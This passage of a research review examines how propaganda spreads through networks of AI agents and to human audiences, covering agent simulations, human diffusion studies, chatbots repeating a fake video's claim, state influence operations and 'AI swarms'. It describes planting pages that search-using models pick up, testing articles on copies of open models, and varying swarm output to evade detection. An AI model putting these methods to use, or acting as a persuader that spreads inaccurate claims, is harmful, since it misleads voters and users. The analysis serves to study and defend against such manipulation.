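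|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.55 | −0.69 | −0.03 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.42 | −0.55 | +0.04 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.25 | −0.37 | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.31 | −0.50 | +0.02 | −0.53 |

Each exposure had little effect, but agents saw about 50 direct posts from each side, which adds up to a shift of roughly 16 to 32 points. Relayed posts usually had much less effect, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relayed argument against the statement was associated with as large a shift as a direct one. An operator who monitored only the known persuader would miss the influence of relayed posts.

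The figures for relayed influence are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge. They set each agent's initial belief by its position in the network, so agents near the opposing persuader started out closer to its view and were also more likely to hear from one another. Some of the apparent relayed influence may be neighbours with similar initial beliefs moving in the same direction.

With only one persuader, the estimated effects of both kinds of exposure were near zero, even though most agents moved toward the persuader in four of the five networks. One possible reason is that nearly all the agents followed the persuader. If they saw about the same number of its posts, there would be little difference in exposure to explain who moved more. Every run also included at least one persuader, so the study can't show how far agents would have drifted from their assigned beliefs through ordinary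 conversation.

A lone persuader pulled agents away from the answer their model gave without any context, while two opposing persuaders left the average opinion close to that answer. When agents hear both sides, the outcome therefore depends heavily on the model's default. In the densest network, a lone persuader moved only 22 to 52 per cent of agents noticeably in its direction, compared with 69 to 83 per cent in the other networks. This fits the idea that a source has less influence when agents also hear from more others, but the evidence comes from only one dense network.

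The simulated agents rarely said they had changed their minds, though their measured beliefs often moved a long way. Only 0.18 per cent of their messages stated a reversal and 12.4 per cent a softening. The mostly neutral comments under propaganda on Moltbook are therefore less reassuring, because the comments in the simulation would also have looked unremarkable, even though propaganda demonstrably worked there.

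### A control group on a real network

Moltbook's agents seem almost impossible to sway and the simulated ones fairly easy to sway, perhaps because of how the researchers set up the audience. The simulated agents discussed one topic over many rounds with a few dozen or a few hundred others, and answered questions about it while the posts were still in their prompts. On Moltbook, an agent sees a claim once among thousands of unrelated posts, and it has its owner's file at every visit. The file acts like a high stubbornness setting in the averaging rules. A future network of agents could resemble either one, depending on how owners configure their agents, and simulations can't settle this by assuming a configuration.

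An experiment on real agents could combine the strengths of both designs. Someone who owns a hundred similar agents could randomly assign half of them to read a forum that contains a harmless invented claim and keep the other half off it. A week later, the owner could ask each agent privately about the claim and search its memory files for it. Meta could do the same on a larger scale by varying which posts agents see, and could use its server logs to identify which agents had loaded the claim, including those that never commented.

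## How spread among machines compares with spread among people

No human community matches Moltbook, but researchers have long studied how news, rumours and habits spread among people. Their findings help separate patterns specific to machines from those found in any network.

### Broadcasts and chains

A post can reach ten thousand people because one celebrity shares it with all of them, or because each reader passes it to a few others. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) looked for both patterns in about a billion events on Twitter. Each event consisted of a post linking to a news story, video, picture or petition, and the reposts that followed.

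Structural virality measures an event's shape as the average number of steps between any two people who posted the link. It is 1.98 if a hundred people repost directly from one user, and 34 if the link passes down a single chain of a hundred reposts.

Most links hardly spread. Every ten new posts led to three reposts on average, and about 99 per cent of postings came from the person who introduced the link or that person's direct followers. Only one event in 4,000 reached a hundred postings. Even pictures and videos with 10,000 or more reposts had a median virality below 3, close to that of a pure broadcast. Petitions scored between 7 and 8, perhaps because few celebrities share them. Goel and colleagues conclude that a link's popularity depends mainly on the size of its largest broadcast.

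An average of 1.3 postings per event corresponds to a reproduction number of about 0.23, far below the threshold of 1 at which spread sustains itself. The exact shape of the largest events is less certain. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) notes that platforms such as X credit every reshare to the original poster, so researchers have to guess who passed a post to whom, and the possible error increases with the size of the event. Goel and colleagues estimate that they identified the right person about 95 per cent of the time.

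Content aimed at AI models also seems to spread mostly by broadcast. A page at the top of the search results reaches every model that runs the query, and in Yu and colleagues' simulation, the articles that benign agents wrote added little to the effect of the source's. Content is harder to trace through a chain of models than through reposts on Twitter, because a repost usually keeps the original link, while a model rewrites what it read.

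### Novel claims and plausible claims

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known study of false news. It covers about 126,000 Twitter cascades between 2006 and 2017, in which some three million people spread stories that fact-checkers had rated true, false or mixed. False stories were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than true ones when the analysis controlled for the original poster's followers, activity and account age. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

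Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories travelled in longer chains and branched more. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the data and found that these differences almost vanished when they compared true and false cascades of the same size. On their account, false news spreads in much the same way as true news but is more contagious. Their finding doesn't undermine the 70 per cent figure, but that figure applies to stories that fact-checkers chose to investigate and may not hold for undisputed news.

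Vosoughi and colleagues suggest that false stories had the advantage because they were more novel. False rumours differed more than true ones from what a sample of users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Well-connected accounts do not explain the advantage, because the people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average. Bots do not explain it either, since they sped up true and false stories equally. In a later analysis, *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media*, false cascades lasted about 150 hours on average and true ones about 72.

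None of this shows that people believed the stories. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) makes this point about such data in general, and suggests that people often pass on stories as gossip. Yu and colleagues' agents had no such motive. They had to publish any claim they accepted, and they accepted plausible claims more often than impossible ones.

People and AI agents may spread different propaganda. A shocking story that few people quite believe could do well on Twitter but badly among agents that repeat only what they accept as true. Those agents could still spread a dull claim about a new wristband that Twitter users would ignore. This difference comes from the agents' instructions as much as from the models. Instructions to attract votes and comments could lead an agent to spread surprising stories too.

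### Reinforcement and the 25 per cent threshold

People can repost a link after seeing it once, but changing a habit usually takes more. In Centola's *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010), people joined online health communities with artificial networks of contacts. The study had more than 1,500 participants, according to Network Dynamics Group's *Spreading Behavior Online*. Some networks were random, and others were tightly clustered, meaning a person's contacts were often connected to one another. Participants were much more likely to adopt the behaviour when several contacts had done so, and it spread farther and faster in the clustered networks.

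Complex contagion predicts this pattern, and the evidence for it in people is stronger than the evidence from AI models. Agents in Huang and colleagues' groups also switched more often after several peers had switched, but that may be because some questions were easier to get wrong. Centola assigned people to networks at random, so differences between people or topics can't easily explain the result.

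*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the human version of the naming game, played by 194 people in ten groups. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

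In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with a larger minority, most members switched. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

Ten groups is a small sample for locating a threshold, and Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 per cent to hold everywhere. In their mathematical model, the threshold is roughly 25 per cent if people base their choices on about the last twelve rounds. It falls if they draw on fewer rounds and rises if they draw on more, but stays well below 50 per cent.

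Ashery and colleagues' language models played a similar game, and the minority needed to tip the group ranged from none to 67 per cent. Differences in memory may explain a little of this range, since the Llama 3 agents had the shortest memory and some of the lowest thresholds. They can't explain most of it, because the same model often needed minorities of very different sizes for different letters. Tipping points therefore occur in both people and models, but a threshold measured in one is of little use for predicting the threshold in the other.

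### The Russian campaign of 2016

During the 2016 US presidential election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts whose operators posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked the Twitter feeds of 1,496 US users to their survey answers from before and during the campaign, and to data on how they voted.

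Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one post from the Russian campaign in their feeds. Most of these posts arrived through retweets by ordinary accounts, not because people followed the Russian accounts. But 1 per cent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and 1 per cent of the Russian accounts supplied 89 per cent of the content. In the final month, the median respondent's feed contained no Russian posts, and the average respondent's contained four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

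The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's policy positions, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. For 17 of 18 measures of attitude, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. They estimated a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Donald Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. The top of that range is larger than Trump's margin of about 0.2 points in Michigan, the closest state he won, though Hillary Clinton would have needed other states as well to win the election.

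The study is good evidence that the campaign on Twitter changed few votes, but weaker evidence about how persuasive the posts were. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did, and most strong Republicans were going to vote for Trump anyway. The study was not an experiment, and it does not cover other platforms or the hacking of politicians' emails.

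A campaign aimed at AI models can avoid some of the obstacles that limited the Russian accounts' influence. If it writes about a data void, it doesn't have to compete with heavy news coverage. A chatbot that searches for the topic also finds the page whatever the user's politics, so the claim also reaches people who don't already agree with it. The Russian case is still a reason not to judge a campaign by its volume. Pravda's huge output is poor evidence of its influence, as was the count of 32 million Americans exposed to the Russian accounts.

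Volume could matter if people take it as a sign of support. *Carthago Delenda Est* (Low, Fung and colleagues, 2024) simulates social media in which bots repeat a position and raise its retweet counts, and users become more likely to adopt it because it seems popular. The model assumes this effect of popularity, although the researchers matched other parts of it to real data. Savcisens and colleagues' AI agents did respond to counts of their neighbours' opinions, so false popularity is a plausible tactic against both people and AI agents.

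### Limited attention

Eady and colleagues counted posts that appeared in people's feeds, but people scroll past much of their feed. A language model processes everything in its prompt, which should make models easier to reach than people. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, one planted result among ten search results was enough to mislead many agents.

But a prompt can hold only a small part of the web. A search engine chooses a few pages, or a forum's software chooses a few posts, and the model never sees the rest. A propagandist who targets models therefore has to get material ranked highly enough to be chosen, which may be easier or harder than catching people's attention, depending on the topic.

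*Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* shows how a propagandist could exploit limited human attention. The simulation's 50 agents are simple programs that gossip about one another's honesty and use Bayes' rule to judge what they hear. With the standard settings, an agent is about nine times as likely to bring up someone it knows twice as well. The propagandist, who never tells the truth, can therefore keep coming up in conversation by making itself familiar.

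When the agents chose their subjects at random instead, the propagandist lost its influence in every shape of network, and opinions stayed close to the truth. The researchers suggest that people could protect themselves by varying the topics they read about, which is easier than checking every claim. They have not tested this advice on people, and it depends on a model in which the propagandist's only goal is to improve its reputation. A reader who follows many topics could also still believe a false article about one of them.

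An agent that browses a forum on a schedule could follow advice to read outside its usual communities if its owner told it to, but a chatbot can't, because its user chooses the topic.

### Asch, Moscovici and private answers

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room, all of them confederates, had given the same wrong answer. Many participants repeated the wrong answer aloud. Huang and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that majorities mainly produce public agreement without changing people's private views. Serge Moscovici argued in 1980 that minorities do the opposite, changing the private views of people who would not side with them in public. Wendy Wood and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 1994 review of many experiments.

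Huang and colleagues' agents often gave the false answer privately without endorsing it in the chat. The researchers compare this to minority influence, but the comparison is only partly right, because people who adopt a minority's view usually know that it is a minority's view. Among the agents that gave the false answer as their own, only 7.6 per cent said that the group had not settled on it. Most apparently thought they were agreeing with everybody else, as in Asch's experiments, except that the agents' private answers changed too.

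The task may explain much of this difference. Asch's participants could see the lines, so they had good reason to trust their own judgement over the group's. The agents had only an uncertain memory of a painter's birthplace and a chat in which several participants sounded sure. A person in that position might well believe the others. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished between going along with a group to be accepted and treating its answers as information. The agents could have been treating the others' answers as information, so the result needn't reflect anything special about machines.

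A model is at a disadvantage because it lacks direct experience. A person who drives over a bridge every day can look at its piers, while a model depends on text or images that somebody else supplies. The disadvantage is smaller when the model can check a claim itself, for example by running a calculation. An experiment could test this by planting false answers to some questions that agents can answer by calculation and others that they can only answer from memory. It would also need groups of people who face the same questions and the same persistent sources.

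In one respect the agents resembled people who talk themselves into a position. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that still held the true answer and spoke first in a round. Of those that endorsed the false claim, 27.8 per cent gave it as their private answer after the round, compared with 1.8 per cent of those that publicly corrected it. Endorsing the claim may have helped change the agents' answers, or the agents that endorsed it may already have been close to switching. The researchers say only a controlled intervention could settle this.

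### Ten copies and one witness

If nine people are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Nine copies of a model that always make the same mistakes will be right only 70 per cent of the time, however firmly they agree. More generally, *n* opinions with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair are worth about

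*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. Ten opinions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8, and with a correlation of 0.9 they are worth 1.1.

In Yu and colleagues' fully connected groups running Qwen3-8B, either all five benign agents accepted a claim or hardly any did. The percentages imply a correlation of about 0.8 or higher between the agents' answers, which makes the five agents worth at most 1.2 independent opinions. The formula doesn't distinguish between possible causes of the correlation, which here include running the same model, reading one another's messages and finding the same pages.

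People share mistakes too, especially when they read the same newspaper, so the difference between people and copies of a model is one of degree. Researchers could measure it by asking the same questions of many copies and many people, all kept from contact with one another. Huang and colleagues found that groups of ten agents resisted a source little better than a single agent did. This is consistent with copies adding few independent opinions, but the agents' failure to defend what they knew could also explain it.

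Propagandists can also test an article on a copy of a model before publishing it, which they can't do with a person. To mislead a million agents running the same open model, they can download the model, try hundreds of versions of the article on it and publish the one that works best.

Using different models should help limit the spread of propaganda, since they make different mistakes, but the benefit may not last if the models learn from one another. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, models from three companies ended up writing nearly the same sentence about Bitcoin.

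### Loyalty and correction

Political loyalty affected which people the Russian posts reached and probably limited the posts' effect on them. An AI agent has no party membership or childhood friends, but its owner can give it a lasting allegiance by writing one into its instructions. Even a short profile had some effect in Orlando and colleagues' simulation, where agents with profiles opposed to a campaign took longer to use its hashtag.

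A model's trained defaults can also act like a loyalty, but every copy of the model shares them. Among people, propaganda that wins over one party's supporters may repel the other's. A model's default on a topic makes nearly all its copies resistant to propaganda on that topic, or nearly all of them vulnerable to it, unless their instructions differ.

Among people, corrections tend to spread less than false claims. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* examined 60 million tweets from around the 2017 French presidential election. On average, people shared each false story 27.3 times and each article debunking one 7.1 times. The real gap may be smaller, because the debunks came from *Le Monde* and the data may have missed those from other newspapers. False stories were also rare, with 4,888 shares in all. These share counts don't measure whether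 the corrections changed anyone's mind.

A correction can reach AI agents more reliably than it can reach people, because the system's operator can send it to every agent. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, such a correction worked far better than the other remedies, though more than a quarter of the agents still accepted the false claims after receiving it. The operator can also delete the false text from the agents' memories, which nobody can do with a person's memory.

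This advantage exists only where somebody has control. A company can correct its own chatbot for all its users at once, but it can't erase notes on an owner's computer, recall a model that people have already downloaded, or take down articles on other people's websites.

### Models as stand-ins for human communities

Many researchers who study networks of models hope to learn about people. Helm and colleagues describe such a network as an "intriguing proxy for human communities", and the attraction is obvious. It would be unethical to feed propaganda to a real town to see what happened, and impossible to run the same town again without it. The case for using models instead depends on four claims:

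1. Models write text that is hard to tell apart from text written by people.
2. A model can therefore stand in for a person.
3. A network of models can therefore stand in for a community.
4. The effect of an intervention on the network therefore predicts its effect on the community.

It is reasonable to claim that language models can write as naturally as people, and Helm and colleagues cite this to support the claim that models can stand in for people. But the second claim doesn't follow, because two speakers can write equally natural sentences and still respond differently to an argument. A stand-in for a person would have to change its mind when a person would, and by about as much. A study by He and colleagues took a step toward testing this by comparing their agents with real Reddit users, but it did not cover responses to propaganda.

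Even a model that imitated one person perfectly would not justify the third claim, because a hundred copies of it would share the same blind spots and agree too easily. Giving the copies different profiles can vary what they say, but they may still make the same underlying mistakes. The connections between them also have to be realistic, including who hears whom, how often, and what people ignore.

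The naming game offers a rare direct test of the fourth claim, because researchers have run similar versions with people and with language models. A simulation with models would have correctly predicted that a committed minority can overturn a convention, but not how large the minority must be, because the size needed depended on the model and even on the letter used.

Helm and colleagues write that their rules for how models interact and learn do not reflect how they think members of a community do so. They call it "imperative" to work with social and cognitive scientists before generalising from simulations to people, and they propose to develop statistical tests of when models can appropriately stand in for people. Until such tests exist, these simulations are better for suggesting hypotheses about people than for estimating the size of an effect. The experiments are still equally good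 evidence about AI models, because models don't have to resemble people to spread propaganda among themselves.

The table sets the main findings side by side.

| Feature | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route | Broadcasts, with few long chains | Shared search results, with relays adding little in the main test |
| Claims that do best | Novel ones, measured by sharing | Plausible ones, measured by acceptance |
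| Minority needed to change a name | About 25% | 0 to 67%, depending on the model and the name |
| Response to a group's wrong answer | Often public agreement without private change | Often private change without public agreement, on questions of recall |
| Independence of opinions | Varies with shared sources | Very low among copies that share a search |
| Correction | Shared about a quarter as often as the false story | Can reach every agent if one operator controls them |

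## Effects on human audiences

A biased network of models has a lasting effect on a person's opinion only if the content survives rewriting, the person sees it, it persuades them, and the change persists. Each step reduces the number of people affected, and these reductions multiply. Suppose a campaign plants a false claim about a candidate in a state with a million voters, and 1 per cent of them ask a chatbot about the subject. If 30 per cent of the answers repeat the claim, 2 per cent of the people who read it change their view, and a third of those still hold the new view a month later, the campaign has changed 20 minds. If ten times as many people asked, it would have changed 200.

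### Passage through a hundred models

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed each text down 100 separate chains of 100 AI agents each, all running Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent received only the previous agent's message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next one. After the last step, the model rewrote the text for a human reader.

| What they measured | At the start | After a hundred steps |
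|---|---|---|
| Details in a news article about libraries | 26 | 8.8 |
| Gap in certainty between the most and least confident of ten texts (0–10 scale) | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Viewpoints in a balanced text on data privacy | 3 | 0.9 |
| Versions of that text that acknowledged trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
| Angry posts still classed as angry | 100% | 94% |
| Disgusted posts still classed as disgusted | 100% | 4% |

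The news article shrank from 195 words to about 50, and most of the lost details disappeared in the first twenty steps. The city's name always remained, but half of the quotations, hedges and percentages were gone within three steps. An agent shortening a message can easily drop a word like "likely", which appeared in the original article when a councilman warned that the budget was likely to increase.

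The pattern probably suits some kinds of propaganda, although none of these texts was propaganda. A plain false statement about who did what, and where, might last because it resembles the details that lasted best. It might also lose any hedges and attributions that would help a reader doubt it, since similar ones vanished from these texts. The chains also made very cautious texts more confident and overconfident ones more moderate, so an outlandish claim might end up sounding measured. When a text on a policy dispute contained several arguments, those rated as stronger kept 25 per cent of their content and weaker ones kept 14 per cent. Which side an argument supported made little difference.

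Propaganda that relies on fear or anger would do worse. After a hundred steps, 96 per cent of anxious posts were still anxious, but only 27 per cent were once the model had rewritten them for a person. For angry posts, the figure fell from 94 to 59 per cent. Most of the posts that lost their original emotion when rewritten became hopeful.

Few news stories pass through a hundred models, and the agents were told to share only the important parts, which encouraged cutting. A different model or prompt might keep more. But the agents dropped so much in the first few steps that even a short chain would probably lose some of the qualifications.

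### The fake video about James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The company Graphika and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that makes fake whistleblower videos. The group spread a similar false accusation about Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, in the previous election.

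The next morning, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the false claim. The sources AI Overview cited for it did not mention the matter. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterm elections.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article, says that the models had absorbed the video's content. They had probably found it through a search, since the timing makes it unlikely that they learned it in training. Brandt also doubts that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots. The group may have benefited from a data void, because nobody had yet published an authoritative rebuttal.

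Brandt argues that chatbots made the claim seem more authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and helped it reach a broader audience than a social media post could. The argument about reach lacks evidence, because the 850,000 views were of the video and the article doesn't say how many people saw a chatbot repeat the claim. NewsGuard had asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, and few voters would ask that unless they had already heard the rumour. The chatbots therefore probably confirmed the story mostly for people who were checking it.

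That could still matter a lot, because someone who checks a rumour may not have decided whether to believe it. The question was also difficult because the video did accuse him, so an accurate answer had to add that the accusation was fabricated. Brandt recommends that chatbots tell users when they have found little information or poorly sourced information, which would have helped here even if nobody had debunked the video yet.

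### Two campaigns behind false fronts

Twelve days before the Talarico video, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had used ChatGPT but reached the public through people and news outlets. OpenAI named the Russian campaign Dark Clark after Mia Clark, the invented head of a think tank called the Social Research Center. The operators recruited researchers in Latin America, who wrote much of the centre's material themselves and apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

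The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. In another fake recording, released during protests in Bolivia, an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

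The Iranian campaign, Bogus Bylines, used seven fake journalists to offer online publications articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. One of these outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

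OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and most score 1 or 2. It gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5, partly because fact-checkers and officials had responded to them. The ratings measure how far a campaign spread, not how many people read or believed its claims. A government may deny a rumour that few people believe, and the followers of a Facebook page may never open a particular article.

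The ratings can also be wrong. In 2024 OpenAI put a campaign called Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Later research found that the partnerships were probably fictional, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged.

In the two 2026 campaigns, the articles reached readers because editors accepted them, while the mass-produced comments failed. Neither campaign owed its reach to the volume of AI text. OpenAI said that both closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that propagandists find AI useful, but weak evidence that it has given them a new kind of power over audiences.

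### From a single article to a conversation

An early experiment on persuasion used GPT-3, a model from 2020. As Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024) describes, Josh Goldstein, Michael Tomz and colleagues chose claims that known propagandists wanted people to believe, such as that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. Some participants saw only the claims, while others read an article arguing for them.

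| What participants read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | about 25% |
| An article by GPT-3 | 43% |
| An article from a real propaganda campaign | 47% |
| A GPT-3 article, with people editing the prompts and discarding weak results | nearly 53% |

Goldstein pointed out that few people have firm opinions on such subjects, and expected a smaller effect on how they vote. Tomz thought the experiment probably understated the danger, since newer models write better and real campaigns repeat their messages. The participants read only one side, which makes persuasion easier than in a public argument.

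Two large studies from 2025 tested conversations instead of articles. In one, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better prompts increased it by up to 27 per cent. Model size and tailoring to the individual mattered less. In the most persuasive set-up, conversations moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original change.

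The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, nearly 30 per cent of the checkable claims were inaccurate. This doesn't show that the false claims made the models more persuasive, because a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of accurate ones. A propagandist also doesn't need a leading model. Olejnik (2025) notes in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* that a small Llama model trained for persuasion matched or beat GPT-4o in several tests.

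In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in their country's election. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The models relied on factual claims and evidence, some of it wrong, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

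Newer experiments by Ghafouri and Ferrara more closely match the situation of someone who reads a text after it has passed through a network. They gave about 200 people per study either an original text or a version relayed through a hundred models. Readers of the original news article answered 81 per cent of factual questions correctly, compared with 42 per cent for readers of the relayed version. Almost none of the second group could identify the councilman who had opposed the library project. These readers noticed that something was missing and rated the article as less informative, but they supported the project about as much as readers of the original did.

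Relaying made two other texts more credible to readers. Both were about artificial sweeteners, one very cautious and one very assertive, and their credibility ratings rose by 0.6 and 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. Readers were no more willing to use sweeteners, however. The originals were deliberately extreme (in one, the claims were called a "mathematical fact"), so the ratings may have risen partly because people prefer normal prose. Relaying a text about a controversial speaker at a university made readers less confident in their position but did not change it.

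A relayed text can gain credibility and still not change minds. This may be because a chain of models removes information, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuade by filling a conversation with information. A claim that has passed through many models may seem believable but lack most of the supporting detail that would have made it persuasive.

### A conversation and a passing mention

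The figures from the 2025 trials do not apply directly to chatbots that pick up propaganda by accident. In the trials, people agreed to discuss politics for several minutes with a model instructed to persuade them. The model could answer objections and bring up new evidence. A chatbot that has found a planted page may mention the page's claim in only one sentence, perhaps with a warning.

The passing mention is therefore likely to have a smaller effect, but someone who asks a chatbot for facts isn't expecting an argument and may be less guarded. If the subject is obscure, the person may also have no earlier opinion to defend. A shopper who has never heard of a particular wristband might accept that it exists after a single sentence, while a voter with a settled view of Donald Trump is hard to persuade in either setting.

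A better test would use questions that people ask a chatbot on their own. Researchers could add a harmless false detail to a random half of the relevant answers, ask both groups about it a month later, and then tell them the truth. Until someone does this, the trials are best read as evidence of what a chatbot can do if its owner, or someone who has altered it, wants it to persuade people.

### The argument about AI swarms

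Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, worry less about chatbots than about large numbers of fake people. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Their central argument runs as follows:

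1. Language models make convincing messages very cheap.
2. Agents can coordinate thousands of accounts without obviously copying one another.
3. The accounts then look like many independent people who happen to agree.
4. People adjust their opinions to what others seem to believe, often more than to evidence.

If all four are true, a single operator could shift public opinion by faking a consensus. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from botnets, which follow fixed scripts, and from campaigns that people direct, using AI to help with the writing. The two campaigns that OpenAI exposed seem to be the last kind.

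The first premise is the best supported. Olejnik ran four small models on ordinary hardware and had them play eight political characters in 180 Reddit discussions, which produced 11,520 replies. The models stayed in character well, and they became more ideological and extreme when they had to answer an opposing argument. One of the four models also did all the scoring, so no person had to read the replies, but this makes the scores less trustworthy. Olejnik did not measure whether the replies would persuade anyone.

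But producing many messages cheaply does not by itself attract an audience. The Stop News campaign used an AI newsreader to present videos on TikTok and YouTube. Its channels had about 1,900 followers each, and its 50 YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views. The least-viewed video that OpenAI counted had 87 views. OpenAI found no sign that other people had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

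Schroeder and colleagues reply that a swarm could learn how to get attention. It could try many versions of a message, see which ones people respond to, and spread those faster than a human team could. It could also join particular communities and stay for months. This is plausible, but it assumes that the swarm gets enough responses to learn from, and 87 views give it hardly anything to measure.

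Simulations suggest that coordination among AI agents is plausible. In one from the University of Southern California, agents with a shared goal soon began to promote one another. The usual objection is that coordination can be detected, because accounts that post the same things at the same times are unlikely to be independent, and detection software looks for this pattern. Olejnik adds that AI characters may be detectable because they are too consistent, since real people vary more from one discussion to another.

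A swarm could vary its wording and timing to avoid detection, and Schroeder and colleagues expect a permanent arms race. They think detection can realistically aim to make swarms more expensive and easier to expose. Detectors will also sometimes flag genuine protests, which can start with a sudden burst of similar posts. The researchers want platforms to look for signs of coordination instead of judging whether the content is true. That protects free speech better, but it does nothing about a single honest-looking website that supplies a false claim to every chatbot.

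They also consider whether well-meaning groups could respond with their own swarms, but doubt the contest would be even, because outrage spreads more easily than careful argument and an honest campaign can't invent people. They would allow defensive agents only with clear labels, independent oversight and proof that a hostile campaign was under way.

The third premise depends on people not knowing that one operator runs the many accounts they see. Those accounts represent only one opinion, and readers who suspect this can ignore them. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that public scepticism is growing and that some people are moving to smaller groups or relying more on verified news outlets. But they argue that suspicion also does harm, because people may accuse real users of being bots, and that a propagandist who wants confusion might even welcome exposure. This may be right, but it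 shifts the argument from people believing in a fake majority to people distrusting everything they read online, which is a different, though still serious, problem.

The last premise is the weakest. Schroeder and colleagues concede that the Russian campaign of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and suggest that its human operators could not test and adapt quickly enough. AI might remove those limits, but not the problem that the Russian posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them. The trials by Hackenburg, Lin and their colleagues don't settle the matter, because they measured the effect of argument and not of apparent popularity. A direct test would show people the same message with different numbers of AI accounts seeming to support it, and track their opinions for weeks.

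A small effect can still be important because, as Tomz notes, many elections are decided by narrow margins. Some of the harms that Schroeder and colleagues describe don't require changing anyone's opinion. For example, a thousand fake accounts could harass a journalist until the journalist stops writing, which requires only the first two premises to hold. On present evidence, such harassment seems a firmer reason to worry about swarms than the prospect of a manufactured majority.

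### How people's posts return to the models

People who read a model's answer may write about it, and models may later read what they wrote. A false claim can then go round in a loop:

1. A chatbot repeats a planted claim to a user.
2. The user believes it, or finds it interesting, and posts about it.
3. A search engine indexes the post, or a developer collects it for training.
4. The same chatbot or another one finds the post and repeats the claim to more people.

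The claim becomes harder to trace each time it passes from a model to a user's post and on to another model. The post is written by a person and comes from a real account, so a filter for AI text or known propaganda sites would let it through, and it would appear to the next model as an independent source.

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on its reproduction number, the average number of new answers that each answer leads to. Suppose a planted page leads to 1,000 answers that repeat the claim, and one reader in a hundred posts about it. If each of those ten posts leads to 20 more answers, the second round has 200 answers, the third has 40, and the total comes to 1,250, a quarter more than the page produced directly. For the claim to sustain itself, each post would have to lead to at least 100 answers. An ordinary post is unlikely to do that, but one that ranks first for a rare search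 term plausibly could.

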